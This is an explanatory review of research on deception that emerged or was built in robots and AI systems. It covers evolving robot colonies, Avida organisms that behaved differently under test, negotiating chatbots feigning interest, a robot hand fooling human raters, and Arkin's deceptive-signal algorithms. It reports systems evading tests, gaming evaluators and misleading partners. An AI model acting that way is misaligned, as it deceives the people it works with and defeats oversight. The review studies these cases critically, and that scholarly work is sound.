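When colonies consisted of unrelated robots and each robot's own score decided whether it reproduced, robots in all 20 replicates tended to glow far from the food. Others should then have learned to ignore blue light or move away from it. In 17 of the 20 replicates they still tended to approach it. Floreano and colleagues proposed this sequence of events:

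1. Robots with random controllers flash at random, so blue light at first carries no information about food.
2. Robots evolve to find the food and stay there. Since most of them now gather in one place, most of the blue light comes from that place, although each robot still flashes at random.
3. A robot that drives towards blue light finds food sooner, and selection spreads the attraction.
4. Once others follow the light, a robot that glows at the food attracts competitors. Selection now favours robots that stay dark there and glow elsewhere.
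5. The light becomes a worse guide, and the attraction weakens, but it does not disappear within 500 generations.

The attraction declined significantly over the last 200 generations, as step 5 requires. As evidence for steps 2 and 3, Floreano and colleagues cited another experiment, in which robots that had to flash at random also evolved to approach blue light. They offered the sequence as a potential explanation and tested it properly two years later.

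### From random light to concealment

For the 2009 study, Mitri and colleagues kept only the treatment with unrelated robots and individual-level selection, and ran two versions of it 20 times each. In one version, each robot's light came on with a probability of one half at each time step, regardless of what the robot was doing. In the other, the use of the light could evolve. The controller now had 33 connections because it had gained an eleventh input, a constant that lets a robot act even when it senses nothing.

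To follow what the light revealed, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue in them. Let p₁ be the share of time in which the food lay in the bluest quarter, p₂ the share for the next bluest, and so on. The uncertainty about the food's direction, and the information I in the light, are

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),
I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

If the light has nothing to do with the food, each share is one quarter and I = 0. If the food is always in the bluest quarter, I = 1.

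When robots flashed at random, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere in every generation after the second, and robots were reliably attracted to it after the ninth. The light indicated where the food was only because robots gathered there, as none had evolved to signal.

The version with evolving lights began in the same way. Information peaked at generation 16, at I = 0.12. This is a modest amount, equivalent, for example, to the food being in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%. The robots then began to switch off their lights, especially near the food, and information fell steeply until about generation 46. From generation 53, robots were less likely to glow near the food than near the poison. Attraction to blue light kept rising until generation 36, then declined.

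Neither the information in the blue light nor the robots' attraction to it fell to zero. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to concealment becoming less advantageous as it spreads. A robot that glows at the food suffers only if others come. While blue light is a good guide to food, it attracts others strongly, and a robot that glows there is at a large disadvantage. As more robots conceal the food, the light becomes a poorer guide, others respond to it less, and glowing at the food does a robot little harm. Mutations keep producing robots that do so, and selection is now too weak to remove them all. If they became common, the light would be worth following again and concealment would regain its advantage. The population settled into this balance after roughly 50 to 100 generations.

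The data give this account moderate support. Selection against glowing at the food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In a further test, the researchers reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then glowed near the food a third less often, as expected if mutation had been maintaining the behaviour. The information in the light did not fall, however, because the robots foraged better and more of them were at the food, so together they produced about as much light there as before.

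Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. About a third moved away from blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Mitri and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain why animals with conflicting interests vary so much in their signals.

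### Honesty by degrees

Clones and strangers are the extremes of relatedness. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested five levels of relatedness under individual-level selection, with 30 replicates of each. Colonies now had eight robots, and six could feed at once. Relatedness was defined as the probability that a robot receiving a signal was a clone of the sender. In a colony of seven clones and one stranger, for example, the sender is one of the seven with probability 7/8, and six of its seven companions are then its clones, so relatedness is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

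The researchers measured the reliability of the light with almost the same formula as before, but left out moments when a robot could see no blue. Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did foraging scores (0.64). Scores improved up to a relatedness of 0.75 and then levelled off, so groups of seven clones and one unrelated robot did not do measurably worse than groups of eight clones.

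In a control experiment, the robots could emit blue light but not see it. Their scores no longer rose significantly with relatedness, which links the earlier improvement to communication. The control also provides some of the best evidence of concealment. Among unrelated robots, the light was a less reliable guide to food when others could see it than when none could. Robots whose light was visible to others had evolved to reveal less than the control robots, which gained nothing by hiding food and revealed it by accident.

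The total amount of glowing showed no significant relationship with relatedness, so counting signals would have missed the link between relatedness and reliability. Among unrelated robots, populations that glowed more tended to forage worse, while among clones they tended to forage better. When Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for each time step of glowing, relatedness was still associated with reliable signalling, but the amount of glowing predicted foraging success better than before.

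### Hiding or lying?

The experiments became widely known as a story about lying robots. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009), an article for *National Geographic*, opens with ten robots prowling around an arena in a Swiss laboratory. Most of the article describes concealment accurately, but the headline and opening suggest something different from what happened.

The controllers evolved in a computer simulation. In a real arena, one generation of 100 colonies, each with ten one-minute trials, would take 1,000 minutes, and a single replicate of 500 generations would take 347 days without a break. At the end of the 2007 study, Floreano and colleagues transferred evolved controllers to physical robots, which behaved as they had in simulation. The published photograph shows the robots glowing around the food, as the honest colonies did.

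The word "deceive" is also too strong for the 2009 results, and perhaps for the 2007 ones. Floreano and colleagues called lighting up away from the food a deceptive strategy. Mitri's thesis describes the same treatment without that label, and Mitri concludes there from the later analysis that the "robots did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. Mitri defines a signal as deceptive only if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than no signal would, and as merely unreliable if it leaves them worse off than an accidental cue would. *The evolution of communication in robots*, Mitri's short summary of the research, likewise mentions only the suppression of cues.

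Several findings support this reading. Robots glowed less everywhere as they evolved, with the largest drop near the food, so much of the light elsewhere may have been left over from the original random flashing. The information index, which measures how well the light predicts the food's direction, was also low. Light that consistently led away from the food would have produced as high an index as an honest signal. Robots with a slight attraction to blue also had the highest average score, although it was not significantly better than that of robots that ignored blue light.

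The main counterevidence is that colonies of unrelated robots scored 4.7% lower with working lights than without. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that reacted extremely to blue light and scored almost nothing. But so few robots could lower the average by only a little over 2%, which leaves about half of the loss unexplained.

The functional definition of deception applies to single flashes as well as to whole signalling systems. A robot that glows in an empty corner, draws a competitor there and keeps more room at the food has deceived that competitor in this sense, even if blue light is still a slightly useful guide to food on average. The 2007 results show where robots glowed and that others approached blue light, so such episodes probably occurred. The 2009 results show that the main change over the generations was dissimulation, in which robots hid the food by going dark.

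### Whether such a small network can intend to deceive

Noble and Cliff (1996), in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, had already listed intentional explanation among the problems of this field. It is tempting to explain a robot that goes dark at the food by saying that it does not want the others to know. The controller allows a more exact description. Its light comes on when a weighted sum of its inputs is greater than zero:

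w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ > 0,

where each x is an input and each w the strength of its connection to the light. Suppose that the four inputs for red light each have a weight of 0.2 and the input for food contact has a weight of −0.9, and ignore the rest. Away from the food, any red light in view makes the sum positive, and the robot glows. On the food, the sum is at most 4 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the robot goes dark. Five numbers are enough for the whole strategy.

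A robot detects other robots only as blue light, and none of its inputs indicate what another robot has seen or is about to do. Its network has no intermediate units that could combine the inputs into a description of another robot, and the robot's memory of touching food or poison fades by half in about 0.7 seconds. The connection strengths stay fixed throughout a robot's life, so it cannot learn from the effects of its own signals.

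Suppose a robot that has evolved to turn off its blue light at the food is placed among robots that cannot see blue light. It would still turn the light off, because nothing in its inputs indicates whether its companions can see it. A deceiver that understood its audience could leave the light on. Only the robot's descendants could come to behave differently, over many generations of selection.

Selection for concealment strengthened and weakened with the robots' attraction to blue light, so the strategy as a whole does reflect how others respond. This population history supports saying that the robots' darkness has the function of hiding food. It does not make the deception intentional, because selection can produce this kind of fit without any understanding in the individual, as it also did in digital organisms that gamed a test.

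### Later extensions

The 2011 study, from the same laboratories, contains the closest thing to a replication. Its treatment with unrelated robots again produced unreliable signals. Other researchers have tested the role of relatedness in different settings.

*Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (2015) reports a selection experiment with bacteria that coordinate by releasing signal molecules. As relatedness within the populations fell, signalling partly broke down, and the bacteria grew less well in a medium where growth depended on signalling. According to signalling theory, this happens because cheats benefit from the cooperative signals of others without contributing. This kind of dishonesty differs from hiding food, but both appear when relatedness is low.

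Two simulation studies looked at helping instead of signalling. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved foraging robots to test the biologist William Hamilton's prediction that costly help spreads when

r × b − c > 0,

where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper. As *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a recent review, describes the experiments, unrelated robots pushed small tokens that earned them the most, while related robots helped each other to move large ones at their own expense. The results matched Hamilton's rule quantitatively. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots with unrelated partners evolved to help less often than chance would produce, in all ten simulations, whereas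 robots paired with their own clones helped often.

Engineers have turned the biological finding into a rule for designing robot swarms. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a swarm does its user's task better the more closely each robot's interest matches the welfare of the group. The Lausanne experiments produced that match in two ways, by building colonies from clones or by rewarding whole colonies, and either was enough to keep the signals honest.

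## Case reports of systems that misled without being designed to

The Lausanne researchers compared several conditions and repeated each many times. Other evidence that deception can arise without being designed comes from single incidents that researchers noticed while working on something else. Well-known examples involve a population of self-copying programs, a negotiating chatbot and a simulated robot hand.

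In each case, the system may also have only exploited a flawed measure without deceiving anyone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping that they would learn to walk or crawl. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. The program recorded their speed correctly, so nobody was wrong about what they had done, but Sims had rewarded the wrong thing. "Deception" fits better when the behaviour misleads a person or another program.

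### Digital organisms that played dead

Avida is a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A program that evolves the ability to do certain calculations receives extra processor time, which helps it multiply (O'Neill 2003, *Digital Evolution*). The computer scientist Charles Ofria, who helped write Avida, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To separate this resistance from the benefit of calculating, he tried to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster.

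Lehman and colleagues report that Avida paused at each mutation and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the others in the population. Replication rates should therefore never have risen. They stayed level at first but then began to climb.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave organisms the same numbers to calculate with. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They passed the test as slow replicators, then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

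Ofria next gave the test environment random numbers, drawn in the same way as those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now did the rewarded calculations at random, only some of the time. One that did a calculation half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during the test. Each mutant was tested only once, when the mutation appeared, but its descendants kept the extra speed for generations. If, for example, such a strain grows 20% more than its ancestor in each round of copying and the test removes half of the first mutants, the survivors' descendants make up the loss in four rounds, because 0.5 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 1.04. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, during the run, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

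The evidence for this is Ofria's own testimony. Ofria is a co-author of the 2018 paper, which doesn't report how many populations, generations or organisms were involved. An earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005) differs in some details. In that version, Ofria simply wanted to see what would happen if digital organisms could not adapt, and the organisms responded to the test by no longer processing numbers. An organism that stops calculating loses its bonus but may go on copying itself, whereas in the later account it stops copying altogether. In both accounts, the organisms behaved differently when they received the test's numbers. The set-up, though not the result, has some independent support from the biologist Richard Lenski, who told O'Neill in 2003 about Avida experiments that tested every mutation before allowing it into the population.

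Lehman and colleagues list the incident under "misspecified fitness functions", together with Sims's falling creatures. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, considers it a more specific problem, a "treacherous turn". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used that term to warn of an AI system that behaves well while people are testing it and pursues its own goals once they can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser applies the term to any system that learns to detect a test, hides unwanted properties during the test and shows them afterwards.

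The organisms' first strategy meets that definition. It was also functional deception, since the pause in copying evolved because it kept the testing program from deleting organisms it should have deleted. Unlike the speed of Sims's creatures, the measured replication rate was false. But the system in Bostrom's scenario works out why good behaviour will get it released, while the organisms needed only a fixed response to certain numbers. The second strategy is closer to exploiting a flawed measure. The organisms no longer behaved differently in the test than in normal life, and they passed because a single trial is a poor way to measure random behaviour.

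### Chatbots that asked for things they did not want

The negotiating programs came from Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two parties exchange typed messages in English to divide a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each party had its own private values for the items, totaling 10 points. Every item was worth something to at least one party, and some were worth something to both. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

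The researchers paid people to play the game with each other and collected 5,808 conversations. They trained a neural network to imitate these, but it gave in too easily, so they improved it with reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, the program played against a fixed copy of the imitator, and training strengthened the word choices that led to high scores. In planning, the program drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each candidate, and sent the one with the highest average score.

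| Version | Score against the imitator | Score against people | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The program's score comes first in each pair, and failed talks count as zero. The version with both improvements outscored its human partners, but it averaged no more points against people than the plain imitator did. It bargained so stubbornly that many people preferred to make no deal.

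Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which a program showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave it up as if making a concession. In their example, a program and a person divide four books, two hats and a ball. The program values each hat at 5 points and everything else at zero. It offers the person the ball and asks for the rest. The person refuses, writing that the ball is worth nothing to them. The program then asks for just the hats and the person accepts, which gives the program all 10 of its possible points and the person 6.

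The person made a false statement about what they valued, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, but the program never did. The program's first offer suggested that it wanted the books, and giving them up made the second offer look generous. But the first offer would also have earned it 10 points, so it lost nothing by asking for the books. It may have asked because its simulations predicted that a later concession would work, or because its score was the same with or without them. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how often the program asked for worthless items with how often it would do so by chance, and checking whether asking got it better deals. Lewis and colleagues report neither test.

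Lewis and colleagues nevertheless write that their agents "learnt to deceive", and note that deceit requires forming hypotheses about another's beliefs. The program could predict its partner's replies because the same network modelled both sides of the conversation, but it had no separate representation of the partner's beliefs, so the evidence for intentional deception is weak. When Facebook announced the research, it said that nobody had programmed the tactic but that people use it regularly, so the program may have picked it up from human conversations rather than invented it. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest, which makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out.

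The programs also often opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues treat this as a language error and suggest that such openings usually came just before the end of the human conversations, so the program predicted that its partner would accept the counter-offer. Under the functional definition, this behavior is about as good a candidate for deception as the feigned interest. The clearest deception in the study was by the researchers, who told participants that their partners were human.

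The researchers wanted the program to get better deals, and their score correctly measured how good a deal it got, though it didn't account for honesty. "Exploiting a flawed measure" is therefore a poor description of the feigned interest.

The project became famous in the press because the programs' messages drifted away from English when reinforcement learning changed both programs at once. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) prints a sample that begins "balls have zero to me to me to me". Other outlets reported that Facebook had shut the programs down after they invented a language, and some implied that the researchers were afraid. According to Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, the researchers simply adjusted the experiment, because they wanted programs that could bargain with people.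 To correct the drift, according to their paper, they kept one program fixed while the other learned, and regularly retrained the learner on human conversations. The drift is not evidence of deception, since the programs had no reason to hide anything from the researchers. The reported cases of feigned interest came from programs trained to keep to ordinary English.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) later measured honesty in negotiation directly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, they trained a small language model to haggle over groceries and rewarded it only for profit. Another language model rated its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Training lowered the rating by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. This supports Lewis and colleagues' general claim that rewarding results alone can make a negotiator less honest. Whether dishonesty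 produced the profit is less clear. When the researchers removed the written messages, trained buyers lost their price advantage, but trained sellers kept theirs while closing far fewer deals.

How deceptive a system appears also depends on the measure. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues tested newer language models on the Deal or No Deal game and three other tasks, such as persuading someone to view a house. Of the four tasks, the game had the largest share of messages that a judging model rated deceptive, about 40%, but the lowest score for how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth.

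### A robot hand in front of the camera

The third case comes from research on training robots without programming a score for them. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the clip that better matches a described task. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give clips scores that explain these choices. If two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

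P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A clip that scores one point higher than another should win a human comparison about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to get high predicted scores. With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of training on the true score on a set of standard simulated robot tasks.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The post gives the incident one sentence and a short animation, and the main text of the researchers' paper on the same project doesn't mention it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which OpenAI says dealt with the problem. The post doesn't mention how many times they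 trained the robot, how often the behavior occurred or who noticed it.

This could happen because depth is hard to judge in a flat image. If people approve of a hand in front of an object as readily as one that is holding it, the reward predictor learns to score both the same. Training then does not favour a real grasp, which is probably harder to learn.

OpenAI describes such behaviour as tricking the evaluators. This wording fits the functional definition because people wrongly believed that the robot was holding the object, and their approval reinforced the behaviour during training. The robot also exploited a flawed measure. Because that measure was people's judgement of a video, exploiting its flaw meant misleading them.

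One way to test whether the robot took the viewers into account would be to move the camera after training. The robot would move its hand to block the new line of sight if it had learned to obstruct the viewers' view, but would keep its hand where it was if it had learned only a rewarded position. OpenAI reports no such test. The success of the white lines doesn't settle the question, since neither kind of robot could win approval with a false grasp once people could judge depth.

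### What single cases can establish

One reliable case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Muehlhauser used the Avida story this way, in reply to people who thought a treacherous turn was unrealistic even for a highly capable AI system. The story shows that a system can behave differently under test without anyone designing it to, but it doesn't show how likely this is, or that a more capable system would do it for the reasons Bostrom gave.

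Case reports cannot show how often systems mislead, because nobody knows how many similar experiments produced nothing unusual. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, then selected from 90 submissions to make a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes, which favours striking stories. But many incidents never appear in print, because researchers usually fix such problems and publish only the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers intend and what they reward is probably the most common surprise in their field, but they present this as an impression and suggest a survey to measure how often such surprises occur.

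The Avida case would probably be the easiest to turn into a proper experiment. The software has been freely available since 2003. A researcher could run many populations with fixed input numbers in the test environment and many with random ones, then count how many in each group evolve to copy themselves more slowly during the test than outside it.

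## Robots programmed to hide and mislead

Wagner and Arkin set out to build a robot that would mislead, whereas nobody designed the digital organisms, the Facebook negotiators or the robot hand to do so. Their algorithm, published in part in 2009 and in full in 2011, determines when a robot should deceive and which false signal it should send. For example, a robot on a base under attack should not mislead its own side, so it has to recognise when to deceive. It then has to leave a false trail that these particular attackers will notice and believe.

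### When to deceive

The test for when to deceive comes from interdependence theory, a theory in social psychology that describes a situation by what each person gains or loses under each combination of choices. Wagner and Arkin derive two conditions from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. A false communication can benefit the robot only if the robot's outcome depends on what the mark does. The robot's and the mark's interests must also conflict, because otherwise telling the truth would benefit the robot just as much.

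The robot therefore calculates two scores. Dependence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the mark's choice affects the robot's outcome. Correspondence runs from −1, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to 1, where both want the same thing. The situation warrants deception if

dependence > 0.49 and correspondence < −0.33.

For the two games below, a short calculation reproduces the published scores. Let A be the average change in a player's payoff when that player cooperates instead of refusing, and P the average change when the other player does. Then

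dependence = P² / (A² + P²),
correspondence = 2AP / (A² + P²).

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 12. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 4 on average, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 8, so A = −4 and P = 8. Dependence is 64/80 = 0.8 and correspondence is −64/80 = −0.8, so the robot should deceive.

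In the cooperative game, each player gets 12 if both cooperate, 6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A and P are both 6, so dependence is 0.5 and correspondence is 1. Wagner and Arkin write that this game fails both conditions for deception, but its dependence is above the 0.49 threshold, so only the lack of conflict rules deception out.

| Situation | Dependence | Correspondence | Published verdict |
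|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative game | 0.5 | 1.0 | No deception |
| Competitive game | 0.5 | −1.0 | Deception |
| Trust game | 1.0 | 0.2 | No deception |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Deception |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends on the payoffs |

The thresholds are adjustable, and small changes to them can change the results. If the first were 0.5 instead of 0.49, the competitive game, a case of pure conflict that Wagner and Arkin compare to poker, would fail the test. The trust game and chicken (in which each player chooses between a safe and a risky action) have identical scores, so the test can't distinguish them. Wagner and Arkin chose the five games to show that the algorithm's results match common sense about when people deceive, and they say confirming this would take psychological experiments.

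The conflict condition also fits badly with one of their proposed uses, a rescue robot that deceives a panicking victim. The robot and the victim have the same goal, a successful rescue, so the test would rule out deception unless the robot's payoffs were set as if the victim were an opponent.

### Choosing a false signal

Suppose that the robot can hide in a left, centre or right corridor and has chosen the left. The seeker can search only one corridor. It gains 10 for finding the robot and loses 10 for missing it, and the robot's payoffs are the reverse. The algorithm of Wagner and Arkin then works as follows:

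1. It takes the true matrix, the table of what each choice would really bring, and finds the search that would hurt the robot most. Here that is a search of the left corridor.
2. It works out the matrix that the mark should believe, by subtracting 20 from the seeker's payoff for searching the left and adding 20 to its payoffs for the other corridors.
3. For each false signal available, it predicts what the seeker would come to believe.
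4. It picks the signal whose predicted effect is closest to the matrix from step 2.
5. The robot sends that signal and hides in the left corridor.

Step 3 uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The robot's position causes heat, sound and tracks, so a seeker that detects these can infer where the robot is. In the published example, all three point to the corridor on the right, and the network gives a probability of 0.931 that the robot is there and 0.0345 for each of the other corridors. A seeker with these beliefs would expect to gain 0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10 = 8.62 by searching the corridor on the right, and to lose 9.31 by searching either of the others.

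| Corridor searched | Seeker's true payoff | Payoff it should believe in | Payoff it expects after the false signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −10 | −9.31 |
| Centre | −10 | 10 | −9.31 |
| Right | −10 | 10 | 8.62 |

The match is imperfect because the centre still looks like a bad choice, but the robot needs only one wrong corridor to look good to the seeker. Wagner and Arkin therefore stopped measuring closeness in step 4 by comparing the matrices entry by entry. They instead compared the average payoff of each of the seeker's choices, which better predicts where the seeker will go.

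They consider the prediction in step 3 the hardest part of deception, for people as well as robots. The reasoning behind it can also go on forever: the seeker may know that muddy tracks are sometimes fake, the robot may know that the seeker knows, and so on. The algorithm avoids this by assuming that the seeker believes every signal.

### Three tests

In the first test, Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 situations with random payoffs and two choices for each side. Of these, 191 (19.1%) warranted deception, and in those a deceiving agent could replace the matrix the mark used to choose. The deceiving agent scored significantly more overall than an agent that never deceived, even when the replacement worked only 80% of the time. Wagner and Arkin admit that this result may look trivial, but they wanted to know how large the benefit was and how quickly it shrank when deception sometimes failed.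 The test provides little evidence about real robots, because the deceiver did not have to find a signal that would produce the false belief.

In the second test, which did require a signal, the hider could leave false heat, sounds or tracks in a simulated building with three corridors. There were eight types of seeker, one for every combination of infrared sensor, hearing and vision, including none at all. Before each game the hider could ask the seeker up to three questions, such as whether it had an infrared sensor, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The hider escaped 78% of the time when it asked no questions and 95% of the time when it asked three. A seeker that guesses at random misses the hider about 67% of the time.

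Most of this improvement comes from choosing a signal that the seeker can detect. A fully informed hider can always do this unless the seeker has no sensors. One seeker in eight has none and has to guess, which it gets wrong two-thirds of the time, so the best possible rate is 7/8 + 1/8 × 2/3, or about 96%. If the hider picks one kind of signal blindly, the seeker has an even chance of being able to detect it, and the rate is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 83%. Seekers without sensors were fooled about 66% of the time and those with one sensor significantly more often, as one would expect if seekers believe everything they detect.

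Wagner and Arkin report thirty runs for each number of questions, but thirty runs cannot produce a result of 78% or 95%. The margins of error, 3 to 5 percentage points, would fit about 240 runs, or thirty for each type of seeker.

The third test used two small wheeled robots with webcams, a hider and a seeker. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. Each robot first drove to each place ten times on its own and recorded which markers it knocked over. On the seeker's trips to the centre, it never knocked over the blue marker, but it knocked over the red one half the time and the green one a tenth of the time. The probability of knocking over only the red marker on the way to the centre was therefore 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.03 for the left and 0 for the right. If the seeker saw only the red marker down, it would calculate the probability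 that the hider was in the centre as 0.45 / 0.48, or about 94%.

To exploit this, the hider knocked over only the red marker before hiding on the left or right. The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures were driving errors. Twice the hider tried to hit the red marker and missed every marker, and three times it accidentally knocked over a marker that pointed to its real hiding place.

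The hider's 15 successes in 20 trials are weak evidence that the deception worked, because a seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would miss the hider at least that often in about 30% of such experiments. The stronger evidence is that the seeker went to the wrong place in all 13 trials where the hider produced the intended pattern. The hider produced the wrong pattern in the other seven trials, two of which succeeded by luck.

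### A seeker that suspected nothing

Those 13 successes also depended on the seeker's program, which had learned what the markers looked like after trips without deception and made no allowance for a hider that turned aside. Wagner and Arkin had each pair play only once before starting afresh, so the seeker couldn't learn from being deceived. They did this to keep the experiment from becoming a contest between two learning programs.

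They also chose not to compare the deception algorithm with a control, reasoning that the field had no established measures, so even a significant improvement might only show that the control was weak. This is a fair worry, but without a comparison the results can't show how much the matrices and the search for a signal add. A much simpler rule, such as leaving a trail to a corridor where the robot isn't hiding, might have done as well against the same seeker.

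That rule would backfire against a seeker that knew the hider's method. The seeker would rule out the corridor with the trail and search one of the other two, finding the hider half the time instead of a third of the time. To prevent this, the hider would have to leave a true trail in one game out of three, so that the trail carried no information. It would then escape 67% of the time, the same as if it left no trail. Kuhn's poker player can profit from bluffing even against an opponent who knows how often it bluffs, but in this game false trails raise the escape rate above 67% only if the seeker trusts them too much.

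### Headlines about a lying robot

Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior* (2010), compares the scenario to a *Terminator* film but describes the experiment accurately. It quotes Wagner on "the learning and use of deception signals by real robots". Discover turned this into the headline *A Hide-and-Seek-Playing Robot Learns How to Lie*, although the article explains that the robot's deceit was programmed and calls the seeker naive.

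Over thirty drives, the robot learned which markers it tended to knock over on the way to each hiding place. The programmers supplied the idea of using that knowledge to mislead, and the manoeuvre of turning aside after the markers. The robot did not get better at deceiving from one trial to the next, and it could not have discovered that honesty sometimes works better. In the same article, *Discover* quotes another news report, which contrasts the hiding robot with the Swiss robots that evolved misleading signals and says that "deliberately implanting deceit is new".

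An earlier robot learned where to hide but did not deceive anyone. In *Children and robots learning to play hide and seek*, Trafton, Schultz and colleagues (2006) studied how children can play the game before they can picture what another person sees. One researcher's daughter, aged three and a half, played 15 rounds. In the first, she stayed in the open and closed her eyes. After she was advised not to hide in the open, she mostly hid under furniture, once under a glass coffee table, or in other rooms. Two years later, when she could take another person's viewpoint, she hid behind something in seven games out of ten.

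The researchers, most of them at the US Naval Research Laboratory, built a model of the younger child's learning and ran it on a mobile robot. The model started with a few facts about what "under" and "inside" mean and improved through spoken feedback on each hiding place. Since the robot could not cover its eyes, it turned its back. When seeking, it looked where it would have hidden.

This robot hid without a description of what the seeker could see, and it left no false clues. Wagner and Arkin, who cite the study, added a partner model and a set of misleading signals. The press treated the two machines very differently. *CHILD'S PLAY* (Borenstein, 2006), an Associated Press story about the Navy laboratory's hide-and-seek robot, presented the research as a step towards "giving robots some humanity".

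### A robot that guarded its stores like a squirrel

Arkin's laboratory went on to borrow a deception from animals. Biologists had observed that tree squirrels normally check on their buried food but visit empty sites when a possible thief is nearby. Shim and Arkin (2012), in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, turned this into rules for a simulated robot. The robot gathers items, stores them in three places and then patrols. If nⱼ is the number of items in store j, a robot at store i goes next to store j with probability

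P(i → j) = nⱼ / (sum of the items in all stores except i).

With 10, 1 and 1 items in the three stores, for example, a robot at the second store goes to the first with probability 10/11. It stays for one second per item, so a longer visit suggests that a store holds more items. When the robot detects a competitor, it patrols three empty places instead, choosing among them with equal probability.

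The competitor wanders until it finds the squirrel robot, then times how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If the stay exceeds a set limit, the competitor treats the place as a store and goes there to steal. The competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to find a real store and start stealing in 30 simulated runs with the deceptive patrol, compared with 7.69 minutes in 30 runs without it. The difference of about 35% is statistically significant.

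The experiment does not show which part of the behaviour helped. A robot that visits empty places also stays away from the real ones, so the false visits might have misled the competitor, or the competitor might just have had fewer true visits to observe. In military deception terms, the delay could have come from simulation or from dissimulation. A third set of runs, in which the robot stopped patrolling whenever it saw the competitor, would have helped separate the two.

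In a later paper, *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, Shim and Arkin tried the rules on real robots in a laboratory with two full stores and three empty sites. They gave the competitor between one and ten minutes to find a full store, and did five runs for each time limit.

| Time limit | Thefts with deception | Thefts without deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 minutes | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
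| 3 minutes | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 minutes | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 5 of 5 at each limit | 5 of 5 at each limit |

Deception made a difference only at three and four minutes, and with five runs each, these counts are weak evidence. A delay can still be useful. Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that a robot guarding ammunition could use such a patrol to gain time until reinforcements arrived. This robot did not learn to deceive, although the magazine described the laboratory as teaching robots to learn deception from squirrels. Its designers wrote the rule that sent it to the empty sites.

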